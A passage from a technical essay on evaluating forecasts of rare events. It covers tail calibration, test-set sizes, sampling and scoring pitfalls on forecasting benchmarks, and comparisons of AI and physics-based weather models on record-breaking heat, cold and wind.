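A tail-calibrated forecaster's curve stays close to the diagonal. The curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio, the number of exceedances divided by the number expected from the forecasts. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts understate how often extremes happen. For example, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a leading physics-based system had an occurrence ratio of 1.14 for the hottest tenth of temperatures and 1.48 for record-breaking ones.

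Suppose three forecasters each give a 2% chance of heavy rain on 1,000 days, so that each expects 20 exceedances. The forecasters work in different places and see different outcomes. The table gives the height of each curve:

| u | 20 exceedances, z evenly spread | 40 exceedances, z evenly spread | 20 exceedances, z mostly near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
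| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The left-hand forecaster is calibrated. The middle one predicts severity correctly but expects half as many heavy-rain days as occur, and the right-hand one expects the correct number but underestimates how heavy the rain will be. When a curve departs from the diagonal, separate plots of the occurrence ratio and the z values help identify the cause.

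Checking only occurrence or only severity would miss serious errors. Forecaster D from the earlier example, who made every loss five times too likely, passes on severity but has an occurrence ratio of 0.2. A forecaster who issues sensible stormy-day and calm-day forecasts in the right proportions, but on random days, would pass on occurrence but fail on severity. The expected number of gales is correct, but most gales come on stormy days, and when one of those days has a calm-day forecast, the wind is far stronger than the forecast made likely.

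### Calibrated overall but wrong in the tail

The usual check on forecasts of quantities uses the position of every outcome within its forecast, without applying a threshold. A forecaster can pass it and still be badly wrong about extremes. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to forecast an even spread from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. Outcomes always land in the top half of the lower forecast's range and the bottom half of the higher one's. Over many cases the positions are spread evenly, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

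When the threshold is 0.9, outcomes exceed it 10% of the time. The lower forecast gives this a 5% chance and the higher one 55%, for an average of 30%, so the occurrence ratio is a third. At a threshold of 0.99, the ratio falls to about 0.04. Severity is also wrong under the higher forecast, which allows excesses of up to 1.1. Actual excesses never pass 0.1, so z is always below 0.1 for that forecast. The errors in the two forecasts cancel over the whole range of outcomes, but not above high thresholds.

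Real models have the same problem. Wessel and colleagues forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. A standard statistical correction of the Met Office's forecasts passed the usual check, but its tail was too thin for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. Two neural-network models, which are more flexible, also failed the tail check. The researchers tested a change to the training objective as a remedy.

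### Rainfall at 112 European stations

Allen and colleagues tried their check on one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements from 2017 and 2018. They started with the 51 scenarios that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues each day. A set of 51 scenarios often assigns heavy rain a probability of zero, so they also tested a smoothed version with the same mean and spread.

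Two further versions used 20 years of past forecasts to correct the scenarios' systematic errors, with the settings that gave the lowest CRPS. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a fairly thin tail. The other assumed a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many observations and which can have a heavy tail. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, which roughly 3%, 1% and 0.5% of measurements exceeded.

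The raw scenarios were badly miscalibrated in the tail, especially at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse. Both corrected versions did much better on the usual check, but the logistic version's tail was still far too thin for heavy rain. Only the extreme value version came close to passing both checks. However, the logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so an evaluator who relied on the average would have picked the forecasts that were unreliable for heavy rain.

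Formal tests mostly agree. At 10 and 15 mm, every method except the extreme value version failed the tests of both occurrence and severity, with p-values of practically zero. The extreme value version's p-values, where a low value is evidence of miscalibration, were:

| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The study calls this version tail calibrated, which is a little generous. But the tests treat all cases as independent, even though one storm can bring rain to many stations, so they probably overstate the evidence against every method. The better severity result at 15 mm may be partly due to the smaller sample, since only about 400 measurements were that high.

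### Uninformed forecasters and missing extremes

A forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes can achieve tail calibration, just as they can achieve ordinary calibration. In a simulation with a million outcomes, Allen and colleagues found that a forecaster who gave that distribution every day passed the check just as well as one who knew each day's risk. A third forecaster, who inflated every forecast by 40%, failed.

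Applying the check separately to groups of cases can expose the uninformed forecaster, if the groups depend only on what people could have known beforehand. Someone who gives the long-run distribution every day will understate the risk on days when a storm is approaching and overstate it on the rest. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring forecasters who stay calibrated when the groups reflect more information. But this method can't rank two miscalibrated forecasters, or two who know different things. A proper score at a threshold chosen in advance is still better for comparing them.

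Splitting the cases also leaves fewer exceedances to count in each group, which makes the check less reliable. Wessel and colleagues could test forecasts of record heat because they had temperatures for about 350,000 land locations, but they warn that there may be too few cases to do the same for tropical cyclones or extreme rain. If rain forecasts do well at a threshold of 15 mm, that is only weak evidence that they would do well at 150 mm.

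Tail calibration therefore has the same limit as proper scores. In the heavy-tailed mixture example, the true distribution and the mixture imply almost exactly the same number of losses above 5 million dollars. Above 10 million, the mixture implies 18% more losses than the true distribution, but losses that large occur only about once in 60 years. A company that checked its forecasts every day would need thousands of years of data to detect the difference.

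## Building a test set with enough rare cases

Even with the right score, a worse forecaster can rank higher than a better one if the test contains too few rare events. A test with thousands of cases may include only a few of these events, and the ranking then depends mostly on luck.

### What a clean record proves

The simplest test counts failures. If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

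$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the test would need about 47,000 trials.

A system that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 74%.

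### Separating a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast

Comparing two forecasters takes a different calculation. Suppose an event has a 1% chance in every case. One forecaster correctly says 1% and another says 0.1%. Let d be the average gap between their scores and s the standard deviation of that gap from case to case. The number of cases needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the table, a positive gap favours the correct forecaster.

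| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| Gap when it doesn't | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Average gap, d | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Cases needed | about 3,800 | about 2,100 |
| Events expected among them | 38 | 21 |

The forecaster who correctly says 1% scores slightly worse than the one who says 0.1% in the 99 cases out of 100 where the event doesn't happen, and makes up the difference in the one where it does. Under the Brier score, the 0.1% forecaster scores better overall if the event happens in fewer than 0.55% of cases, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the threshold is 0.39%. That is further from the true rate of 1%, so chance is less likely to reverse the ranking.

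Detecting a tenfold understatement of risk takes roughly 21 events under the log score and 38 under the Brier score, however rare the event is. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the test set needs about 210,000 cases under the log score or 390,000 under the Brier score. Smaller errors take more events to detect. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk takes about 10,000 cases under the log score and 12,000 under the Brier score.

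Overstated risk is easier to catch. If someone estimates a 1% risk and 300 cases pass without an event, that is evidence that the estimate is too high, because a true 1% risk would produce no events in 300 cases only about 5% of the time.

Current AI benchmarks are much smaller than this. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compare AI agents with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. They calculate that detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 questions, using a one-sided test and assuming that events are as likely as not. But on events with a 1% chance, even perfect foresight improves the score by only 0.0099. After about 350 forecasts each, the three best agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, too little to rule out chance.

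### Testing whether a gap is real

Real forecasts vary from case to case, so evaluators have to estimate the noise from the data. The usual method is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's in each case and computes

$$t=\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\text{average gap}}{\text{estimated standard deviation of the gap}}$$

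If the forecasters are equally good on average, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Forecasts for several periods ahead need a correction, because two year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters can both miss the same recession. The evaluator therefore adds the correlations between neighbouring gaps to the noise estimate.

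In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that a weighted score rarely makes this test better at detecting differences in the tail. In the first simulation, outcomes followed a standard normal distribution, and the test compared that distribution with one that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. They moved the threshold further into the tail while enlarging the sample, so that about five outcomes always fell beyond it. The test with weighted scores became more powerful at extreme thresholds because the samples were larger. With the same large samples, the ordinary log score did as well or better.

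A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 partly explains this. When one of two fully specified distributions is the true one, the most powerful test at any given false-positive rate uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the whole dataset. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores. A weighted score ignores some of the data, such as exactly where the ordinary outcomes fell, and so discards evidence about which distribution is right.

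The theorem doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues designed a second simulation to favour weighting. The forecasts differed only above zero, neither was exactly right, and each sample had 100 outcomes. When the better forecast had the lighter tail, raising the threshold made two of the three weighted scores better at identifying it. When the better forecast had the heavier tail, all three scores lost the ability to identify it as the threshold rose, and two increasingly favoured the worse forecast.

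When no outcome passes the threshold, the forecast with the lighter tail scores better, whether or not it is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of passing the threshold and another gives 0.01%. In 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that nothing passes. The second forecaster then scores better in every case, only because it assigned less probability to something that didn't happen. Lerch and colleagues point out that this effect may partly explain even the success in the first half of the simulation.

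A designer should choose a test large enough to produce a few dozen rare events and report how many occurred. Discarding tests without such events and running new ones until a disaster occurs would be selecting tests by their outcome.

### When weighting is worth the noise

Weighting adds noise, but it is worthwhile when an ordinary score would rank the wrong forecaster higher for the purpose. More data makes that problem worse, because the wrong ranking becomes more likely to be statistically significant. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 10 and 100, forecaster B gave a 0.1% chance of the large loss instead of 1%, and forecaster C overstated the chance of a small one. With 3,800 cases, there is about an 80% chance that B will score significantly better than C on the ordinary CRPS. There is about the same chance that C will score significantly better on a threshold-weighted CRPS that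 counts only thresholds from 10 upward. Both results would be correct, the first for accuracy across all thresholds and the second for accuracy on large losses, which is what an insurer needs.

If one forecaster is likely to be better across all outcomes, the ordinary log score will usually reveal the difference with fewer test cases than a weighted score. In the US growth and inflation data that Lerch and colleagues analysed, the threshold-weighted CRPS generally gave weaker evidence of differences between the models than the ordinary CRPS. I would report both ordinary and weighted scores, and base the decision on the weighted one only if the test had enough extreme outcomes.

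### Oversampling risky cases

Forecasts are often cheap to collect, but finding out what happened is expensive. In such cases, a designer can capture many more of the rare events on the same budget by oversampling cases that looked risky beforehand.

Suppose a health service has 100,000 messages from patients and can afford to trace what happened to 2,000 of the senders. Some messages mention a warning sign of stroke, such as sudden weakness. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain two or three strokes. The service instead draws 1,000 messages from each group:

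| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Strokes | 100 | 20 |
| Messages sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 98 |
| Weight | 2 | 98 |
| Model's mean Brier score | 0.048 | 0.0002 |

This sample should contain about 50 strokes. To recover the score for all 100,000 messages, the evaluator weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

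$$\frac{2\times1{,}000\times0.048+98\times1{,}000\times0.0002}{100{,}000}\approx0.0012$$

The unweighted average of the sample is 0.024, about twenty times too high. Truthful reporting is still the best strategy with the weights, because they depend only on the message's content. If the service also wants strokes to count for more than their frequency, it can multiply by a separate weight for the stakes, as long as that weight also depends only on the message's content.

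Choosing messages with a warning sign can make the test set much smaller. Suppose one model correctly gives patients with a warning sign a 5% risk, another gives them 1%, and the two agree about everyone else. Telling the models apart with the Brier score takes about 930 messages with a warning sign, or about 47,000 messages drawn at random.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive a formula that shows where to look. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b to an event with true probability q, the variance of the gap between their Brier scores is

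$$4q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

When two models give the same forecast for a patient, they get the same score whatever happens, so finding out what happened to that patient can't help choose between them. A designer who already has both models' forecasts can concentrate on the messages where they disagree most. Weighting each chosen case by the inverse of its chance of being chosen leaves each model's expected total score unchanged, so a model can't improve that score by changing its forecasts to influence which cases the designer picks.

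Statisticians call the two-group version stratified sampling. In *importance sampling*, every case can have its own chance of selection, perhaps based on a rough estimate of its risk. (Related methods can estimate how often a language model produces a rare output of its own.)

Very large weights can make the score unreliable, though. The sample will probably contain none of the 20 strokes without a warning sign. If it does contain one and the model missed it, that patient adds about 0.001 to the score, nearly doubling it. Either way, the sample provides almost no information about these patients, and weighting can't add any. The best split between patients with and without a warning sign depends on whether the aim is to compare models or to measure one. To estimate one model's overall score as precisely as possible, the service should trace only about 440 patients with a warning sign and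 1,560 without.

### Picking cases by outcome

A sample of all 120 stroke patients and 120 of the others chosen at random would be simpler to build, but it would make strokes look far too common. Half the patients in that sample had a stroke, compared with about one in 800 in the full set. The stroke rate is 98% instead of 5% among patients with a warning sign, and 14.5% instead of 0.02% among those without one. As with the questions about bank collapses, a model that gave accurate probabilities for the full set would seem to understate the risk.

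Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection can correct the sample if the designer knows exactly what those chances were. Each stroke patient gets a weight of 1, and each of the others gets a weight of about 832. But the estimate of false alarms then depends on only 120 people, each representing about 832. When the cases come from news reports, nobody knows the chances of selection, so the sample can't be corrected this way. The method can't be used at all for events still in the future.

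### Errors in the answer key

Automation can supply more questions, but rare events need an unusually accurate answer key. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* used language models to write 1,499 forecasting questions and later to determine the answers, with an estimated accuracy of 95%. That is respectable for ordinary questions, but suppose each event had a 1% chance of happening and the system was equally likely to make a mistake whether the true answer was yes or no. The key would then contain about 14 correct yeses and 74 false ones, and a forecast of 5.9% would score better than the true probability of 1%.

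Paleka and colleagues show that forecasters can also score better under the log score by being cautious when some answers in the test set are wrong. In their model, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a forecaster who avoids the extremes beats one who reports the true probabilities. If 5% of the answers are wrong, such a forecaster does best by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. A designer can remove most of the damage by having people check every answer marked yes, since there are few of them.

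### When one event decides many questions

All these sample sizes assume independent cases. If questions come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions give about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 50 questions about the same crisis with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than five. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, 72,136 yes-or-no questions belonged to just 1,367 events. They sensibly averaged the scores within each event before averaging across events.

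Correlation also lets a forecaster top a leaderboard by gambling. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every question in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of a yes. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know the result of the toss, says 50% each time. A gambler who always says two-thirds has a worse expected log score (0.75 against 0.69, where lower is better), but on a long test beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If another gambler always says one-third, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

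With rare disasters, the tempting gamble is that nothing will happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a banking crisis each year. In a crisis 20 out of 100 banks fail, and otherwise none do. Each bank then has a 1% chance of failing. These are the mean Brier scores of three forecasters:

| Forecast for every bank | Quiet year | Crisis year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (honest) | 0.0001 | 0.1961 | 0.0099 |
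| 0% | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.0460 |

The honest forecaster has the best long-run average but never has the best score in a single year. Someone who always says 0% wins in quiet years, and someone who always expects a crisis wins when one comes. Distinguishing the honest forecaster from the one who says 0% would take 31 years of forecasts if banks failed independently, but it takes about 600 years because crises hit many banks at once.

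This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody gambles on purpose. When a benchmark compares many models with different biases, the top model is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit the period. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that the same election or crisis doesn't determine the results in all of them. A few periods still won't be enough for a crisis that happens once in twenty years.

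### Prizes for the top few

Prizes can make it worthwhile to distort forecasts even when questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others. Honest forecasts gave this forecaster a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These figures are the best of many noisy simulations, so they probably overstate the gain a little. The incentive to distort one forecast shrank a lot once the tournament had about ten questions.

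Paying everyone in proportion to their score removes the incentive, at least for forecasters who don't mind risk. For AI models, the equivalent of a prize is being chosen for deployment, so a company that picks the top model on a leaderboard runs the same kind of contest.

Sempere and Lawsen also found that forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their average Brier score by answering easy ones. Someone with an average of 0.16 would protect it by skipping every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. The problem particularly affects rare events, because answering questions about remote risks is an easy way to lower the average. Requiring everyone to answer every question prevents this.

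The other problem was in how Good Judgment Open and similar platforms scored forecasts at the time. They averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the few forecasts made by then determined the whole score. If it didn't, those forecasts were a small part of a long average, so their weight again depended on the outcome. For an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance during the rest of the year, the opening forecast with the best expected score was 74%. For a 1% risk confined to the first day of a two-year question, the paper gives 99.86%, but its own method gives about 88%. Even 88% means the score strongly rewards exaggerating the risk, which would be terrible on a question about, say, nuclear war.

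### How current benchmarks choose questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses 500 questions per round. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from templates applied to databases of conflicts, share prices and other statistics. The two halves count equally. On market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, which adjusts for difficulty without changing the incentive to forecast honestly. It then converts the average to an index on which 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores about 50.

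As Yang and colleagues described it in 2025, Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day from the prediction market Kalshi. It selects them for popularity, variety and recurring formats, and excludes forecasts made in the three hours before the answer is known. Many of its questions have low probabilities because an event such as a championship has dozens of possible winners. But a long-shot team is very different from a rare disaster, because some team has to win, while the disaster may never happen. Selecting for popularity probably also leaves out risks that few people trade on.

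Neither benchmark seems to publish the share of its questions that concern rare events. The nearest figure is Dominus's own count for ForecastBench, in which half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Those questions include near-certain successes as well as remote risks, and a 4% chance is not very remote by the standards of disaster planning. The database half of ForecastBench has some more promising questions, such as a template in the 2024 set that asked whether a type of conflict event would become more than ten times as frequent as usual in a given country.

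Slow-moving risks get less attention. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026 by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, pointed out that the benchmark's questions resolved so far were mostly short-term.

The comparison with humans is especially weak on rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, used human forecasts that all came from one round in 2024. According to Dominus, only 57 of that round's market questions had answers by August. Even if all 57 had been about independent 1% risks, most likely none of the events would have happened. The institute has announced a new human round and has also announced questions that ask for quantiles, which could test judgments of size as well as likelihood.

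ForecastBench could build a rare-event test from its existing questions by grouping them according to the market price that every forecaster sees in advance. If a quarter of the market questions in each round had prices below 5%, and the average risk among them were 2%, one or two of these unlikely events would happen per round. Collecting the 21 to 38 events needed to detect a tenfold understatement of risk would take about 17 to 30 rounds if the questions were independent. ForecastBench had run 33 rounds by August 2026.

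## Comparing AI and physics-based weather models on record-breaking events

Weather researchers can check forecasts for hundreds of thousands of places twice a day, so they have far more rare events to study than most forecasting benchmarks contain. They still reached opposite conclusions about whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking weather, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

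Physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere behaves. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather, and they cost much less to run. They may forecast record-breaking events poorly, because a new record is more extreme than anything in the training data for that place. Most comparisons use HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, as the physics-based model.

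### The conflicting studies

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all cases in 2020, but when only records were counted, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature went past the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it was. The researchers concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT,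 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Two years earlier, *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) had found AI models competitive. GraphCast beat HRES at most lead times on the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of cases. Olivetti and Messori also graded only the cases that turned out extreme, so that flaw can't by itself explain why their results differ from Zhang's. But their extremes were much milder: one case in 20 counted as extreme, whereas only about one in 1,100 of Zhang's cases was a heat record. They acknowledged that their main score wasn't proper, and got mostly similar results from a proper one.

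In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring it. GraphCast then scored better than HRES on record-breaking events for every weather variable and lead time they tested.

### Why a good average forecast falls short of records

All these models give a single number for each place and time. Developers usually train the AI models on squared or absolute error, so the forecasts tend towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes. Even perfect forecasts of the mean look too low when compared with only the highest outcomes, as in Tichy's supermarket example.

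Suppose temperatures at some place follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5°C around the seasonal average, and 90% of the variance is predictable. A perfect mean forecast then falls short, on average, by 10% of the departure from the seasonal average. It is typically 1°C too low on days that turn out 10°C above average, and 1.5°C too low on days 15°C above. If the old record was 14°C above average, the typical forecast for a day 15°C above average doesn't reach it.

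The shortfall grows in a straight line, much like the one Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecaster extrapolates well. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the extrapolation argument. The objection doesn't prove that the AI models extrapolate well, because a line steeper than the unpredictable variance can explain would still indicate a real problem.

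HRES simulates a single future rather than an average, so it doesn't smooth out extremes. Wessel and colleagues say this is why it does well on records, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the example, a random draw from the correct distribution would also be 1.5°C too low, on average, on the 15°C days. The draw's extra randomness would raise the mean squared error on those days from 4.5 to 7. To beat the AI forecasts on records, HRES must predict more extreme temperatures than a random draw would, or contain information that the AI forecasts lack.

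### The same forecasts under several scores

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues applied several scores to one set of forecasts. Zhang, the lead author of the study that favoured HRES, was a co-author. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022 and lead times from one to ten days. All four models started from the same estimates of the current weather, and the researchers checked them against the same data. The results for records over land, excluding Antarctica, were:

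| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome-restricted squared error | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | HRES worst at longer lead times, Aurora generally best |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | HRES best at short lead times, no consistent winner later |

The outcome-restricted squared error is the ordinary squared error averaged over the N cases in which the outcome y exceeded the old record t:

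$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i>t_i}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Here x is the forecast, and false alarms don't count.

The threshold-weighted squared error comes from Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*. It starts by writing the squared error as a sum over every threshold θ between the forecast and the outcome:

$$(x-y)^2=\int_{\min(x,y)}^{\max(x,y)}2\,|y-\theta|\,d\theta$$

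Each θ can stand for a user who takes a precaution if the forecast is above that temperature. When the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of θ, that user makes the wrong decision, and the cost grows with the distance between the outcome and θ. Taggart keeps only the thresholds in the region of interest. For thresholds above the old record, this gives:

| | Record occurs | No record |
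|---|---|---|
| Record forecast | (x − y)² | (x − y)² − (t − y)² |
| No record forecast | (y − t)² | 0 |

The average covers every case, and reporting the mean gives the best expected score. If the mean is below the old record, any other forecast below the record does equally well.

Threshold-weighted scores can reveal differences that an ordinary average hides. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes earlier work in which mean squared error showed no significant difference between meteorologists' temperature forecasts and automated ones. Threshold-weighted mean squared error showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

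### Whose costs the score reflects

Suppose the old record is 40°C. If the forecast is 38°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, the forecast is a miss and scores 4. If the forecast is 42°C and the temperature reaches only 38°C, it is a false alarm and scores 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases, but more of the false alarm's error falls on thresholds above the record. Biegert and colleagues warn that this three-to-one ratio isn't an economic judgment, and that the score may not suit people for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

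The ratio matters because the models made very different mistakes. These are the figures for heat records over land, pooled over all lead times:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false | Records forecast per actual record | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
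| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |

A model that never forecast a heat record would probably beat HRES on the threshold-weighted error. The 47% of records that HRES missed account for only 6.5% of its total error. If the other 53% exceeded the old records by similar margins, this model would have about 14% of HRES's total error. Its error would still be lower than HRES's if those margins were three times as large. Gilbert's imaginary forecaster similarly beat Finley by never predicting a tornado. Pangu-Weather rarely forecast cold and wind records, missing at least 94% of them, and it often beat HRES at longer lead times.

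The score is still proper in that it correctly rewards forecasts of the mean, but the mean is seldom a record. Someone deciding whether to open cooling centres needs to know about a 20% chance of record heat, which a forecast of the mean may not show.

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 wrong. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 wrong. Switching from Aurora to HRES would therefore catch 26 more records and add 88 false alarms. For someone who takes the forecasts at face value, HRES is the better guide if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which corresponds to a decision threshold below 23%. For cold and wind records, the break-even ratio is about 2. On these figures, many emergency services would presumably choose HRES, even though it does badly on the proper score.

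The figures also depend on the region. With the oceans and Antarctica included, HRES forecast only 0.36 heat records for each one that occurred, and even its outcome-restricted error for heat was higher than Aurora's.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

A forecaster who is reluctant to forecast records can have the same information as one who forecasts them freely. To check this, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into calibration and discrimination by recalibrating the forecasts:

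1. Sort the cases by forecast.
2. Replace each forecast with the average outcome after similar forecasts, merging neighbouring groups if a higher forecast had a lower average outcome.
3. Score the forecasts again. The improvement measures miscalibration.
4. Compare the recalibrated forecasts with always forecasting the overall average. Their advantage measures discrimination.

For example, if days forecast to reach 42°C reach only 39°C on average, recalibration lowers the forecast to 39°C. If the old record is 40°C, the recalibrated forecast no longer exceeds it.

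Discrimination was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was the lowest. Calibration explained most of the differences in score, and HRES's miscalibration rose steeply with lead time. The forecasts therefore contained roughly the same information about records, but HRES forecast records much more often.

Miscalibration here means failing to match the mean outcome, which a single simulated future isn't meant to do. In the earlier example, when a random draw is 15°C above average, the outcomes that follow would have a mean of 13.5°C above average, so even a perfect simulation would fail this test.

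#### Recalibration before scoring

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) introduced the potential CRPS, which removes this difference before scoring. At each place, a statistical method replaces every single-number forecast with a probability distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts. The method makes the average CRPS as low as possible while requiring that higher forecasts get higher distributions. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so a model that is always 3°C too cold gets the same score as the same model without that bias.

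This is a fair way to compare the models' raw output, since weather services routinely correct it before publishing. In their June study, Biegert and colleagues used the threshold-weighted version for thresholds above the record. But they fitted the corrections to the same 2020 data they scored. Those data contained 28,490 monthly heat records, spread over a third of the grid points, or about three for each point that had any. A forecaster could not have learned the corrections for records in advance from so few cases.

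They partly addressed this by fitting the corrections for HRES and Pangu-Weather to 2018 and 2019 and testing them on 2020. The ranking mostly held for the top and bottom 1% of outcomes, although hindsight generally helped more at extreme thresholds. This result is somewhat reassuring about moderate extremes, but less so about record-breaking events.

There is also evidence that HRES's forecasts contain more information about records. Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down by various amounts and counted hits and false alarms each time. At any given hit rate, HRES's record forecasts were correct more often than the other models'. This check counts false alarms, so the forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain the result. But applying the same shift everywhere can't correct biases that vary from place to place, as the recalibration does, which may account for some of the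 disagreement. HRES also did better in a check limited to cases where both it and GraphCast forecast a record, but that check leaves out every false alarm that HRES alone raised.

### AI models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts, so evaluators can compare them directly with physics-based ensembles instead of having to interpret a single number. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against the European centre's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the European ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the European ensemble's score by 14%.

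Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected European ensemble did equally well on this measure, at 9–16%, but records occurred only 72% as often as it predicted.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European one at thresholds increasingly far beyond the old record. The AI ensembles forecast heat and cold better at almost every threshold and lead time, and their advantage for heat grew with the threshold. For wind, their advantage faded at higher thresholds and longer lead times. These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI models in general can't forecast unprecedented weather, although both studies cover only 2022.

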